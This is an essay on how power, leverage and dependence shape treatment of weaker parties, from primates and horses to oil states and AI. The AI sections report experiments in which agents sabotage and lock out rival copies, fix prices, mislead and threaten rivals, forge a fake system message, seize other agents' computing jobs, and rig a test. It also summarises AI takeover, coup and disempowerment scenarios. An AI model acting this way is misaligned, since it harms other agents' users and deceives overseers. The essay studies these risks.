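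People seem to use an alternative as leverage more readily. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues describe a game in which two players had to agree on one of two outcomes. Each outcome gave one player 600 lottery tickets and the other 200, so the players preferred different outcomes. One player could also leave the game and take a guaranteed 300 tickets. Only 20% of players with this option took it, and when they stayed, the pair settled on that player's preferred outcome about 90% of the time. The other player could work out that nobody would turn down 300 tickets to settle for 200.

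But an animal can have leverage without understanding it. In an experiment on wild vervet monkeys, Cécile Fruteau and colleagues trained a middle-ranking female to open a box of food for her whole group, and the others began to groom her more. When the researchers trained a second female to open the box, the group no longer depended on the first one alone, and the others groomed the first one less, even though her skill had not changed.

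### Strength and bargaining between the sexes

Male and female primates provide a broader comparison, because species differ greatly in how much larger the males are. Lewis and colleagues collected other researchers' descriptions of 79 species and found that males had more power in 58% of them. Males were more likely to have more power where they were much heavier than females or had much longer canine teeth. Females had more power where there were more males for each female, and where few females were fertile at the same time. Both conditions make willing mates scarcer for males, which should give females more leverage.

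Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) covered 121 species in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*. They had records of who won aggressive encounters between the sexes for 151 populations, and called one sex strictly dominant if it won more than 90% of these encounters.

| Who won | Populations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Males strictly dominant | 25 | 17% |
| Females strictly dominant | 20 | 13% |
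| Neither | 106 | 70% |

Males look much less dominant in the study by Huchard and colleagues than in the earlier one, partly because Huchard and colleagues counted males as dominant only if they won nearly every encounter. Lewis and colleagues complain that researchers who called a species male-dominant often did not say on what grounds.

A modest advantage in strength leaves room for bargaining that a large one mostly removes. Where the sexes were the same size, females won a median of 84% of encounters. Where males were moderately larger, either sex could win more of them. Once males were more than 50% heavier, the balance shifted quickly towards males. Lewis and colleagues likewise think that male dominance limits female leverage, since patterns other than male power are rare where males are much larger.

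This is a correlation, and these species differ in more than size. Large males tend to evolve where males fight over several females, and females in such species may also find it harder to avoid unwanted males. Huchard and colleagues found no strict female dominance in species where one male mates with several females. In monogamous species, 53% showed it and none showed strict male dominance. Females also did better in species that live in trees, where they can escape more easily. Force was likewise less effective against serfs and freed sugar workers when they could leave.

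Patas monkeys are an exception. Males are far larger than females, yet females won up to 61% of encounters in some populations and none in others. Lewis and colleagues suggest an explanation in the species' very short mating season, when extra males join the groups and females may have unusual leverage. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing patas groups.

### How female bonobos overcome larger males

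Male bonobos are also larger than females, but females often outrank them. To find out why, Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues used 30 years of records from six wild communities in *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (2025). Females won 61% of 1,786 conflicts with males. Their share of wins ranged from 18% in one community and year to 100% in another, so the researchers could look for factors that changed with it.

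Surbeck and colleagues found no increase in females' power when several showed sexual swellings at once. If leverage explained the differences, their power should have increased, because no single male can guard them all and males therefore have less to gain from aggression. The proportion of males in a community did not matter either. It would have mattered if males who kept losing to each other also began to give way to females.

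Female coalitions directed 85% of their attacks at males, and females won more conflicts in the communities and years with more of these attacks. A female is weaker than a male and would probably lose if she fought him alone, but females can be stronger when they act together. On this evidence, their power is closer to dominance than to leverage.

The result is based on only 15 yearly records from five communities. The effect of coalitions fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers allowed it to differ between communities. Females who already have power may also be more willing to attack. Leverage may still have mattered earlier in the species' evolution. Surbeck and colleagues recall that in one of these communities, a female with a full swelling was more likely to win a conflict with a male.

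Coalition attacks were rare, averaging about one every 11 days in the most active community and one every 200 days in the least active. They can cause severe injuries, and males sometimes stay away for weeks afterwards. A male that yields to a lone female may therefore be responding to an attack by several females that he saw or suffered weeks earlier.

Females in some other species have leverage that male strength cannot easily overcome. A female spotted hyena's anatomy makes mating impossible without her full cooperation. Female fossas, cat-like predators from Madagascar, choose mating sites high in trees, which males have difficulty reaching. In both cases, a physical obstacle to forced mating protects the female, so she would lose that protection if the obstacle disappeared.

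### Prestige among people

People can also gain influence without force, through prestige. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished prestige, where others defer to someone because they want to learn from them, from dominance, where others defer out of fear. A skilled hunter can't simply hand over his skill, so learners need him to let them watch closely. In return, they offer him favours, praise and respect. People try to stay near those with prestige and copy them, but tend to keep away from those they fear.

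Prestige resembles leverage because the learner wants something that is hard to take by force, but it mostly benefits the more capable party. A person with a rare and useful skill may not need to threaten anyone, since others already offer their help. Greater productive capability can therefore remove the need for force as well as increase the resources it takes.

Joey Cheng and colleagues tested whether both routes work among strangers. In a 2013 study, small groups of students imagined that they had crashed on the Moon and ranked equipment by its usefulness for survival. Each student first made a private list, and the group then agreed on a joint one. The researchers judged influence by checking whose private list the joint list most resembled and by asking group members and outside observers who had been influential.

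Students had more influence if other group members saw them as dominant (forceful and intimidating) or as prestigious (skilled and worthy of respect). Group members tended to like the prestigious students but not the dominant ones. In a second study, people who watched recordings of the groups looked longer at both types than at other members.

Both routes therefore brought influence, even in a short task between equals. But the forceful students could not beat anyone or take their food, so the experiment shows the effect of an intimidating manner, not of real coercion. It was also too short to show whether a group would eventually turn against a bully. Strauss and colleagues report that dominance and prestige coexist as routes to influence in human groups more generally.

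Prestige has limits as a substitute for force. It lasts only while others want to learn and cannot learn as well elsewhere, and a teacher's pupils may become rivals, like the second vervet monkey at the food box. It also gets a person only what admirers are willing to give. A famous surgeon may find many people willing to assist in operations but few willing to give away their houses. Prestige also does little for people who have no skill that the stronger party wants to learn.

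## Do more capable AI systems try harder to control other agents?

Species or people that differ in ability usually differ in many other ways too. AI agents allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can give an agent a larger network or more time to think, keep everything else the same, and observe how it treats others. A few experiments come close to this, but most compare models that differ in several ways at once. Many also measure selfishness, such as whether an agent keeps its money to itself, rather than whether it controls what others do.

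### Apples and wolves

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) had pairs of agents learn two simple video games by trial and error. In Gathering, players collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back. Players can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player from the game after two hits. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a catch is worth more if both wolves are nearby.

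Agents with larger neural networks fired at their rivals more in Gathering, but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by saying that larger networks are better at learning whichever strategy is harder. In Gathering, that strategy is attacking, because hitting a moving rival takes skill, whereas an agent can pick apples while mostly ignoring the other player. In Wolfpack, it is coordinating with a partner, which is harder than hunting alone.

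Agents that gave more weight to later rewards were less cooperative in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only afterwards. This resembles Garfinkel and Skaperdas's result about parties that care about the future. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were more cooperative in both games. In Gathering, the extra experience improved dodging more than aiming, so force became less effective even though both players were more skilled.

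When apples grew back very quickly, even the far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack. One agent couldn't collect all the apples by itself, so it gained nothing by removing the other, and aiming took time away from picking.

### Reasoning models that keep their money

Most recent experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are much better at mathematics and planning than ordinary models. Researchers have often compared the two in games about sharing.

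In one such game, each of four players can keep some points or put them into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. A player who puts in one point gets half a point back, so each does best by keeping everything. But if everyone gave, they would all double their points. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in 96% of trials. When they made the model work through 15 steps of reasoning first, it gave in 33%.

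They then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four makers. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in the pot game and in the prisoner's dilemma, a similar two-player game.

| Models, ordinary / reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Pot game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
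| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair of models, though hardly at all for Claude. These games measure selfishness, but Li and Shirado's punishment games come closer to measuring control, because a player can give up its own points to take points from someone who has behaved badly. When the victim was a third player, GPT-4o punished the offender in 98% of trials and o1 in only 59%. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws from others rather than attacking them, neither helping them nor giving up points to discipline them. In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, however, reasoning reduced punishment in one game and increased it in two.

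Punishing others gains an agent nothing in a game played once, but over many rounds it may persuade them to contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent got 20 points to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Agents could also join an institution that gave them another 20 points to spend on rewards or punishments. Each point spent either gave the recipient one point as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

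Some reasoning models contributed very little. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 points on average, against 13.7 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Meta's Llama 3.3. But the researchers also ran the reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of effort, which is a much cleaner test because only the amount of thinking changes. Its payoffs can also be used to estimate how much it punished. Without punishment, an agent would end a round with an average of 40 points plus 0.6 for each point contributed. For GPT-4o, which never punished, this gives 48.2, close to the reported 48.1. The last column of the table shows the difference between the payoff without punishment and what o3-mini's agents actually got.

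| Effort setting of o3-mini | Average contribution | Average payoff | Points lost to punishment, per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | about 2 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | about 5 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | about 11 |

With more thinking, o3-mini contributed more and punished much more. At the highest thinking setting, the agents ended up with less than the 40 points they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Results at that setting varied a lot between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, this one model tried harder to control others when it had more capacity to think, and the control seems to have been a waste.

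Memory is another ability that researchers can vary within one model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see one past round, and only 25% of the time when it could see 80. But Google's Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated about 100% of the time however many rounds they could see. This experiment, too, measured selfishness.

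### Taking what a neighbour has

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which two agents were placed side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per turn, and an agent died when its energy ran out. Each agent could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its remaining energy.

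GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that aggression appears only in larger models. The contrast between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which never attacked, fits that conclusion. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit it, because it is a later and generally stronger model that never attacked. Nor do the two Gemini models, which attacked equally often although one is smaller.

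The samples were also tiny. The percentages and their spread match six trials per model, so 83% means five out of six. When the researchers told GPT-4o it was playing a game, it attacked in one of six trials. Even if the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a more realistic test, in which 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all of them. Any agent could stop or shrink another's jobs. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night on average. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times a night, and Claude Opus 5, the stronger of the two Claude models, never did so.

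This measures something close to dispossession, and among the Claude models the stronger one did less of it. But the group usually produced more valuable work in total on nights when an agent seized a neighbour's share than on other nights in the same scenario, perhaps because the agents stopped some less important jobs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the neighbour had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

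Opus 5 looked less restrained when the agents ordered food or booked trips together. In 72% of these episodes, at least one agent overrode a request made on behalf of another agent's user, about the same as the 74% for Sonnet 5. Many of the failures probably came from poor coordination. Another agent had nearly always sent the request, but the agent that placed the order could see it only 47–67% of the time.

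Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied the opposite behaviour, yielding to other agents, in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*. In one test, an agent had filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs when a second agent arrived and could not start. Grok 4.3 gave up places most often, followed by GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often. Across the wider set of tests, Opus 4.8 showed more consideration when it had to give up less to help, so a model busier with valuable work might help others less even if it isn't trying to harm them.

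In this test, the agent with less power was the one that tried to control the other. One Gemini agent that was stuck waiting sent a Kimi agent a fake system message saying the simulation was over and telling it to cancel its jobs. Models usually recognised such messages as tricks.

### A turf war between copies

The closest test of control by force is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Their tasks were incompatible, and each had enough access to the shared machine to lock the others out. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each of several models, and each run lasted up to four hours.

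Every model resorted to sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised harmful code as a rival's work. The models differed mainly in how the fights ended. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, which did best by far in Anthropic's tests of group decision-making, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

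Anthropic does not treat this as proof that stronger models are more peaceful. In some runs, agents based on Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview settled the conflict by force, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. In the report's terms, these models had more coercive capability but made less lasting use of it. Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly.

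Mythos 5 also found a way to win without force. In several runs, the agents agreed to test the three versions of the program and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had given them. Someone who only counted lockouts would think the agents had shown restraint, even though the winner got everything it had been fighting for.

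### Cartels, captive customers and threats

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has a simulation in which each model gets $500 and a year to run a vending machine. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models share a location and can email each other, trade and send money. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold chocolate at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

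Price-fixing harms customers, but the rival sellers agree to it, so by itself it doesn't control them. Misleading rivals about suppliers is manipulation, and overcharging a rival with nowhere else to buy exploits its dependence. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a later model, Claude Fable 5, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was also the only model to propose price-fixing when it played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

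Such behaviour did not increase steadily from one Claude model to the next. Opus 4.8 came between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels and no deception or power-seeking of the kind seen earlier. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors. Perhaps ruthlessness increases earnings in this game and Anthropic had trained some of it away, or perhaps Opus 4.8 was worse at business.

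A July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition suggests that being more ruthless doesn't always earn a model more money. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Claude Opus 5 went further. It broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, put threats into business emails and tried to control its rivals by becoming their wholesaler. Both articles present Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but TechFeed reports that figure as Opus 5's average over five solo runs. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

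Threats were much more common in a nuclear crisis game designed by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival powers. Each turn they chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

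Payne's game measures attempts at coercion, but it compares models from different makers rather than models of different capability. Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest of the three models, threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Gemini. The situation mattered more than the model. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak on Payne's thousand-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, which may explain part of the change, but GPT-5.2 was equally capable in both sets of games.

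A more capable model may also get more of what it wants by bargaining well. In simulated supply deals, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that differences in capability between models from the same maker shifted the split of the gains by about 17 percentage points, while each side's patience shifted it by about 35. The models used no force, so this advantage is not control in the sense used here.

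### What else changes with capability

When a company releases a stronger model, it has usually changed the training too. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven makers through 38 games. A model's maker was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

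Cooperation in Google's models rose from 8% to 57% over successive generations, while in OpenAI's smaller models it fell from 50% to 1.5%. If capability itself made models more or less cooperative, both should have moved in the same direction. Part of OpenAI's fall may be due to size, because the series starts with a Mini model and ends with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Anthropic's top models cooperated about 70% of the time and its budget models about 40%. Within a generation, larger models tended to be more cooperative, contrary to what Li and Shirado's results on reasoning would suggest.

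An average cooperation rate can also hide why a model cooperates. In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. We would expect Gemini's behaviour from an agent that values cooperation only as a means to other goals. A game with no known final round would not have revealed this difference between the models.

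Small changes to a test can matter as much as the choice of model. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how much models cooperated, even though it leaves the best strategy unchanged. The effect depended on the model and the language. A difference of a few points between two models in one game is therefore weak evidence about their general behaviour.

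Designers also decide what a game rewards. According to *Andon Labs*, a page summarising Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, the instructions for Vending-Bench Arena threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. An agent that believes the threat has a reason to harm its rivals that an ordinary shopkeeper lacks. Similarly, Anthropic's three programmers could not all succeed, and Payne's leaders had to win or lose. Such games can show what models will do under pressure, but not how often they would do it in ordinary work.

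The models in the July vending round were reportedly aware they were in a simulation. This could make them more ruthless, since nobody gets hurt, or better behaved, since someone is probably watching. In Masumori and Ikegami's study, calling the situation a game made GPT-4o attack less but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack rate at 50%. So we can't correct for a model's awareness of a test by assuming it always shifts behaviour in the same direction.

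Perhaps the most important limitation is that many of these experiments match equally capable agents against each other. Three copies of Mythos 5 are each more capable than an older model, but none is more capable than the others. An agent may favor a truce when its rivals can lock it out in return. These matches don't show whether Mythos 5 would offer the same truce to three copies of a much weaker model, which matters more for domination.

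*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studied groups of language model agents in which some had earlier turns or greater rights to take from a shared resource. It found that cooperation was fragile once power was unequal. But the experimenters assigned that power, and all four agents in a group ran on the same model, so the powerful agents were no more capable than the others.

Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for agents with more parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. This is limited evidence about how a model treats weaker ones, but if the pattern holds more widely, the agents least able to look after themselves would also get the least help.

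## What protects the weaker party once the stronger no longer needs it?

Anthropic's copies of Claude could retaliate, but a weaker party that can't may still be safe if the stronger one depends on it. A farmer feeds his horse through the winter because he will need it to plough in spring. The same need makes him keep it in harness. If he buys a tractor, he no longer has a reason to work the horse or to feed it.

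A stronger party in the farmer's position might then neglect the weaker one by no longer spending anything on it, displace it by taking the land, food or energy it lives on, or control it more tightly than before. Control can tighten even when there is little to gain from exploiting people whose work nobody needs, because they can still get in a ruler's way and the ruler loses less by treating them harshly.

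### Horses after the tractor

The number of horses and mules in the United States kept growing for years after the first cars went on sale. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures:

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The horse population fell by 88% in 45 years. Machines had at first increased demand for horses, as in the first stage of Hanson's model. Railways, for example, had created work for horses hauling goods to and from the stations.

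Tractors then did the same farm work faster and at lower cost. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study from the South in which farmers who used a tractor instead of mules saved up to half their operating expenses per acre on some jobs.

Some of the unwanted animals became pet food. Csorba divides the number killed for animal food in inspected slaughterhouses by that year's fall in the population, and gets 6% for 1940 and 49% for 1956. These figures overstate slaughter's share of deaths, because the fall in population doesn't count dead animals that foals replaced. The population shrank mainly because owners stopped breeding replacements, not because of slaughter. Horses seldom live past 30, so nearly all those alive in 1915 would have died by 1960 anyway.

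The comparison shows that a population can shrink drastically when its work loses value, even if nobody wishes it harm. It doesn't predict a similar collapse in human numbers, because people decide for themselves whether to have children.

The number of horses later recovered. The American Horse Council estimated that there were 9.2 million in 2003, many kept for recreation and company. That recovery depended on people liking horses, since a farmer who valued them only for ploughing would have kept none.

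### When neglect becomes dangerous for a ruler

Unlike horses, people can rebel, which changes what a ruler gains by neglecting them. The amounts in this example are invented and are per citizen per year. Schools and clinics cost the ruler 4 and keep citizens content. A citizen pays 10 in tax with these services and 3 without them. If the ruler provides no services, unrest costs him 5 unless he spends 6 on police. He could also drive people off their land, which costs 6 and brings in 1.

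Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What changes | Services | Neglect | Police | Removal | Best for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | −2 | −3 | −5 | Services |
| Machines do the citizens' work, so they pay no tax | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | Services |
| Better technology cuts the cost of police to 1 and of removal to 3 | −4 | −5 | −1 | −2 | Police |
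| Citizens become too weak to cause trouble | −4 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Neglect |
| The land becomes worth 6 | −4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | Removal |

In the second row, the ruler gets nothing from his citizens but still pays for their schools, because an uprising would be worse for him. They lose this protection only when he can also use force against them easily. He then has reason to control, neglect or displace them, depending on how much trouble they can cause and what their land is worth.

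### Rulers who live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation concerns rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes. A government that relies on taxes earns more when its people earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts. It also has to keep taxpayers reasonably willing to pay. These incentives are weaker for a government that relies on oil, because it needs only a few skilled workers and a port to earn its income.

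*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI, reports a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were poor when their long-serving autocrats took power, and each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

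Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had reason to buy support with public services. His situation resembles the second row of the table. It also means oil income alone doesn't determine how a ruler treats people.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. That fits the theory, since oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if he receives the income. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study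 by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but strong democracies did not.

Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is less convincing. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals, and nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But these minerals are still in the ground, so they bring the government no income, and the country has been through long wars.

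Norway is the best-known counterexample. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden therefore doubts that countries in a very different position could easily copy it.

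Norway's government also still depends on its people. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians staff the army, the courts and the tax office. Norway is good evidence that institutions can survive a large new source of income, but not evidence of whether they can survive when the government no longer needs anyone.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that AI could create such a government. They expect companies first to hire fewer junior staff as AI takes over simple tasks, then to replace people further up the hierarchy. Income tax disappears along with wages, and governments come to rely on taxes from the companies that make and use AI. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises towards the share of revenue that oil states get from oil.

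Once people's work no longer brings in money, spending on their education no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. They argue that governments will have less reason to fund schools even if, as some people object, parents will always want human teachers.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil eventually runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people in its army and offices, but AI and robots could replace them too.

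Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. Automation directly removes the first reason, but a government that can lose an election still has to please voters who pay no tax. The argument therefore depends on whether elections keep working after most people lose their economic importance.

Drago and Laine think that institutions eventually follow economic incentives. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that nearly all farming societies became hierarchical, while industrial ones needed educated workers and gave them more freedom. That pattern spans thousands of years, so it is little help in estimating how quickly a modern democracy would decay.

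Who owns the AI companies also matters. The government of an oil state usually owns the oil or sells the right to extract it, while AI profits go first to companies. If most people own shares in those companies, they could lose their wages and still have an income that does not depend on a ruler's generosity. If a few people own nearly all the shares, the government will depend on those few.

### Losing influence without a takeover

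*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tries to seize power. The argument covers culture as well as the economy and the state.

In their account, people influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also simply because institutions cannot run without them. A state needs people to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and apply its laws. Soldiers can refuse an order to shoot, and an official can decline to enforce a cruel rule. If AI does these jobs, the open kinds of influence may remain but be weaker, because the state would depend less on people.

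Competition encourages companies and states to replace people, even if no one wants people to lose influence. A company that keeps slower human managers may lose customers to one that does not, and a state that keeps human soldiers may fear a rival that has replaced them.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution may be unable to protect people from another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. A later government could cut the payments, and people couldn't respond with a tax strike because they would no longer be paying tax.

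They describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people stay rich but have a shrinking share of the economy and little say in where society goes. In the severe one, people cannot afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People are incapacitated if they can no longer get food and shelter or build a decent life, disenfranchised if humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation, and dominated if others hold illegitimate power over them. Disenfranchisement without incapacitation is the mild outcome. Incapacitation and domination can also occur separately, since neglected people could go hungry without anyone giving them orders and a tightly controlled population could be well fed.

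Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest where they treat dependence as a protection. The sugar planters of Barbados depended completely on their workers, which gave the planters a reason to jail people who tried to farm for themselves. Being needed helps people most when they can also leave, strike or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have done terrible things while relying on people, but reply that such systems eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove even this limit. The limit is real, but slavery lasted for centuries despite it.

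*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume unhindered progress in AI, which it considers unlikely because technology develops within a wider society. AI systems have kept improving quickly, so the objection is stronger against forecasts of how soon courts, armies and companies will hand over their work to AI than against forecasts of AI progress itself.

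### Seizing power with fewer helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a faster and more deliberate route. Anyone seizing a country has always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

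The more members a plot needs, the less likely it is to hold together. Suppose a plot fails if any member refuses to take part or reports it, and each member has a 90% chance of staying loyal. A plot with 20 members then has a 12% chance of holding together, and one with three has a 73% chance. Real plotters influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could reduce the number of helpers needed. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government or the army later adopts. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons that nobody else has.

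In the first case, the same purchase makes the stronger party less dependent on the weaker and better able to use force against it. A robot soldier replaces a person who could have refused orders. It is therefore more worrying for a state to automate its security forces first than its farms.

The three authors do not think such coups are inevitable. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest ones. Shared access also protects against a leader who evades the first two measures, because his opponents would have AI of their own.

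### Facial recognition in China

China's use of facial recognition shows how AI can already make it easier to control people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. It then compared how much facial-recognition technology local police and security agencies bought after periods of more and less unrest.

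When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18 events in a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4, so this result describes the response to large surges.

Unrest and purchases might both have risen for some other reason, such as rapid local growth. To address this, Beraja and colleagues also made an estimate using only the variation in unrest that weather predicted. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm affected whether residents joined in, but it had no obvious link to police budgets. This method gave a larger increase in purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

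Agencies bought more facial recognition technology where they faced more unrest, so simply comparing places with and without it would not show whether it worked. The study instead looked at weather that usually encourages unrest, and tested whether it had less effect in places that already owned more of the technology. An additional standard deviation of facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where agencies had also bought cameras, the reduction was more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

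AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no comparable effect, so general modernisation is a less likely explanation for the result. But the technology was not randomly assigned to places, and the estimate is imprecise, with data compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja concludes that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". The evidence supports that, though Beraja and colleagues also write that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability.

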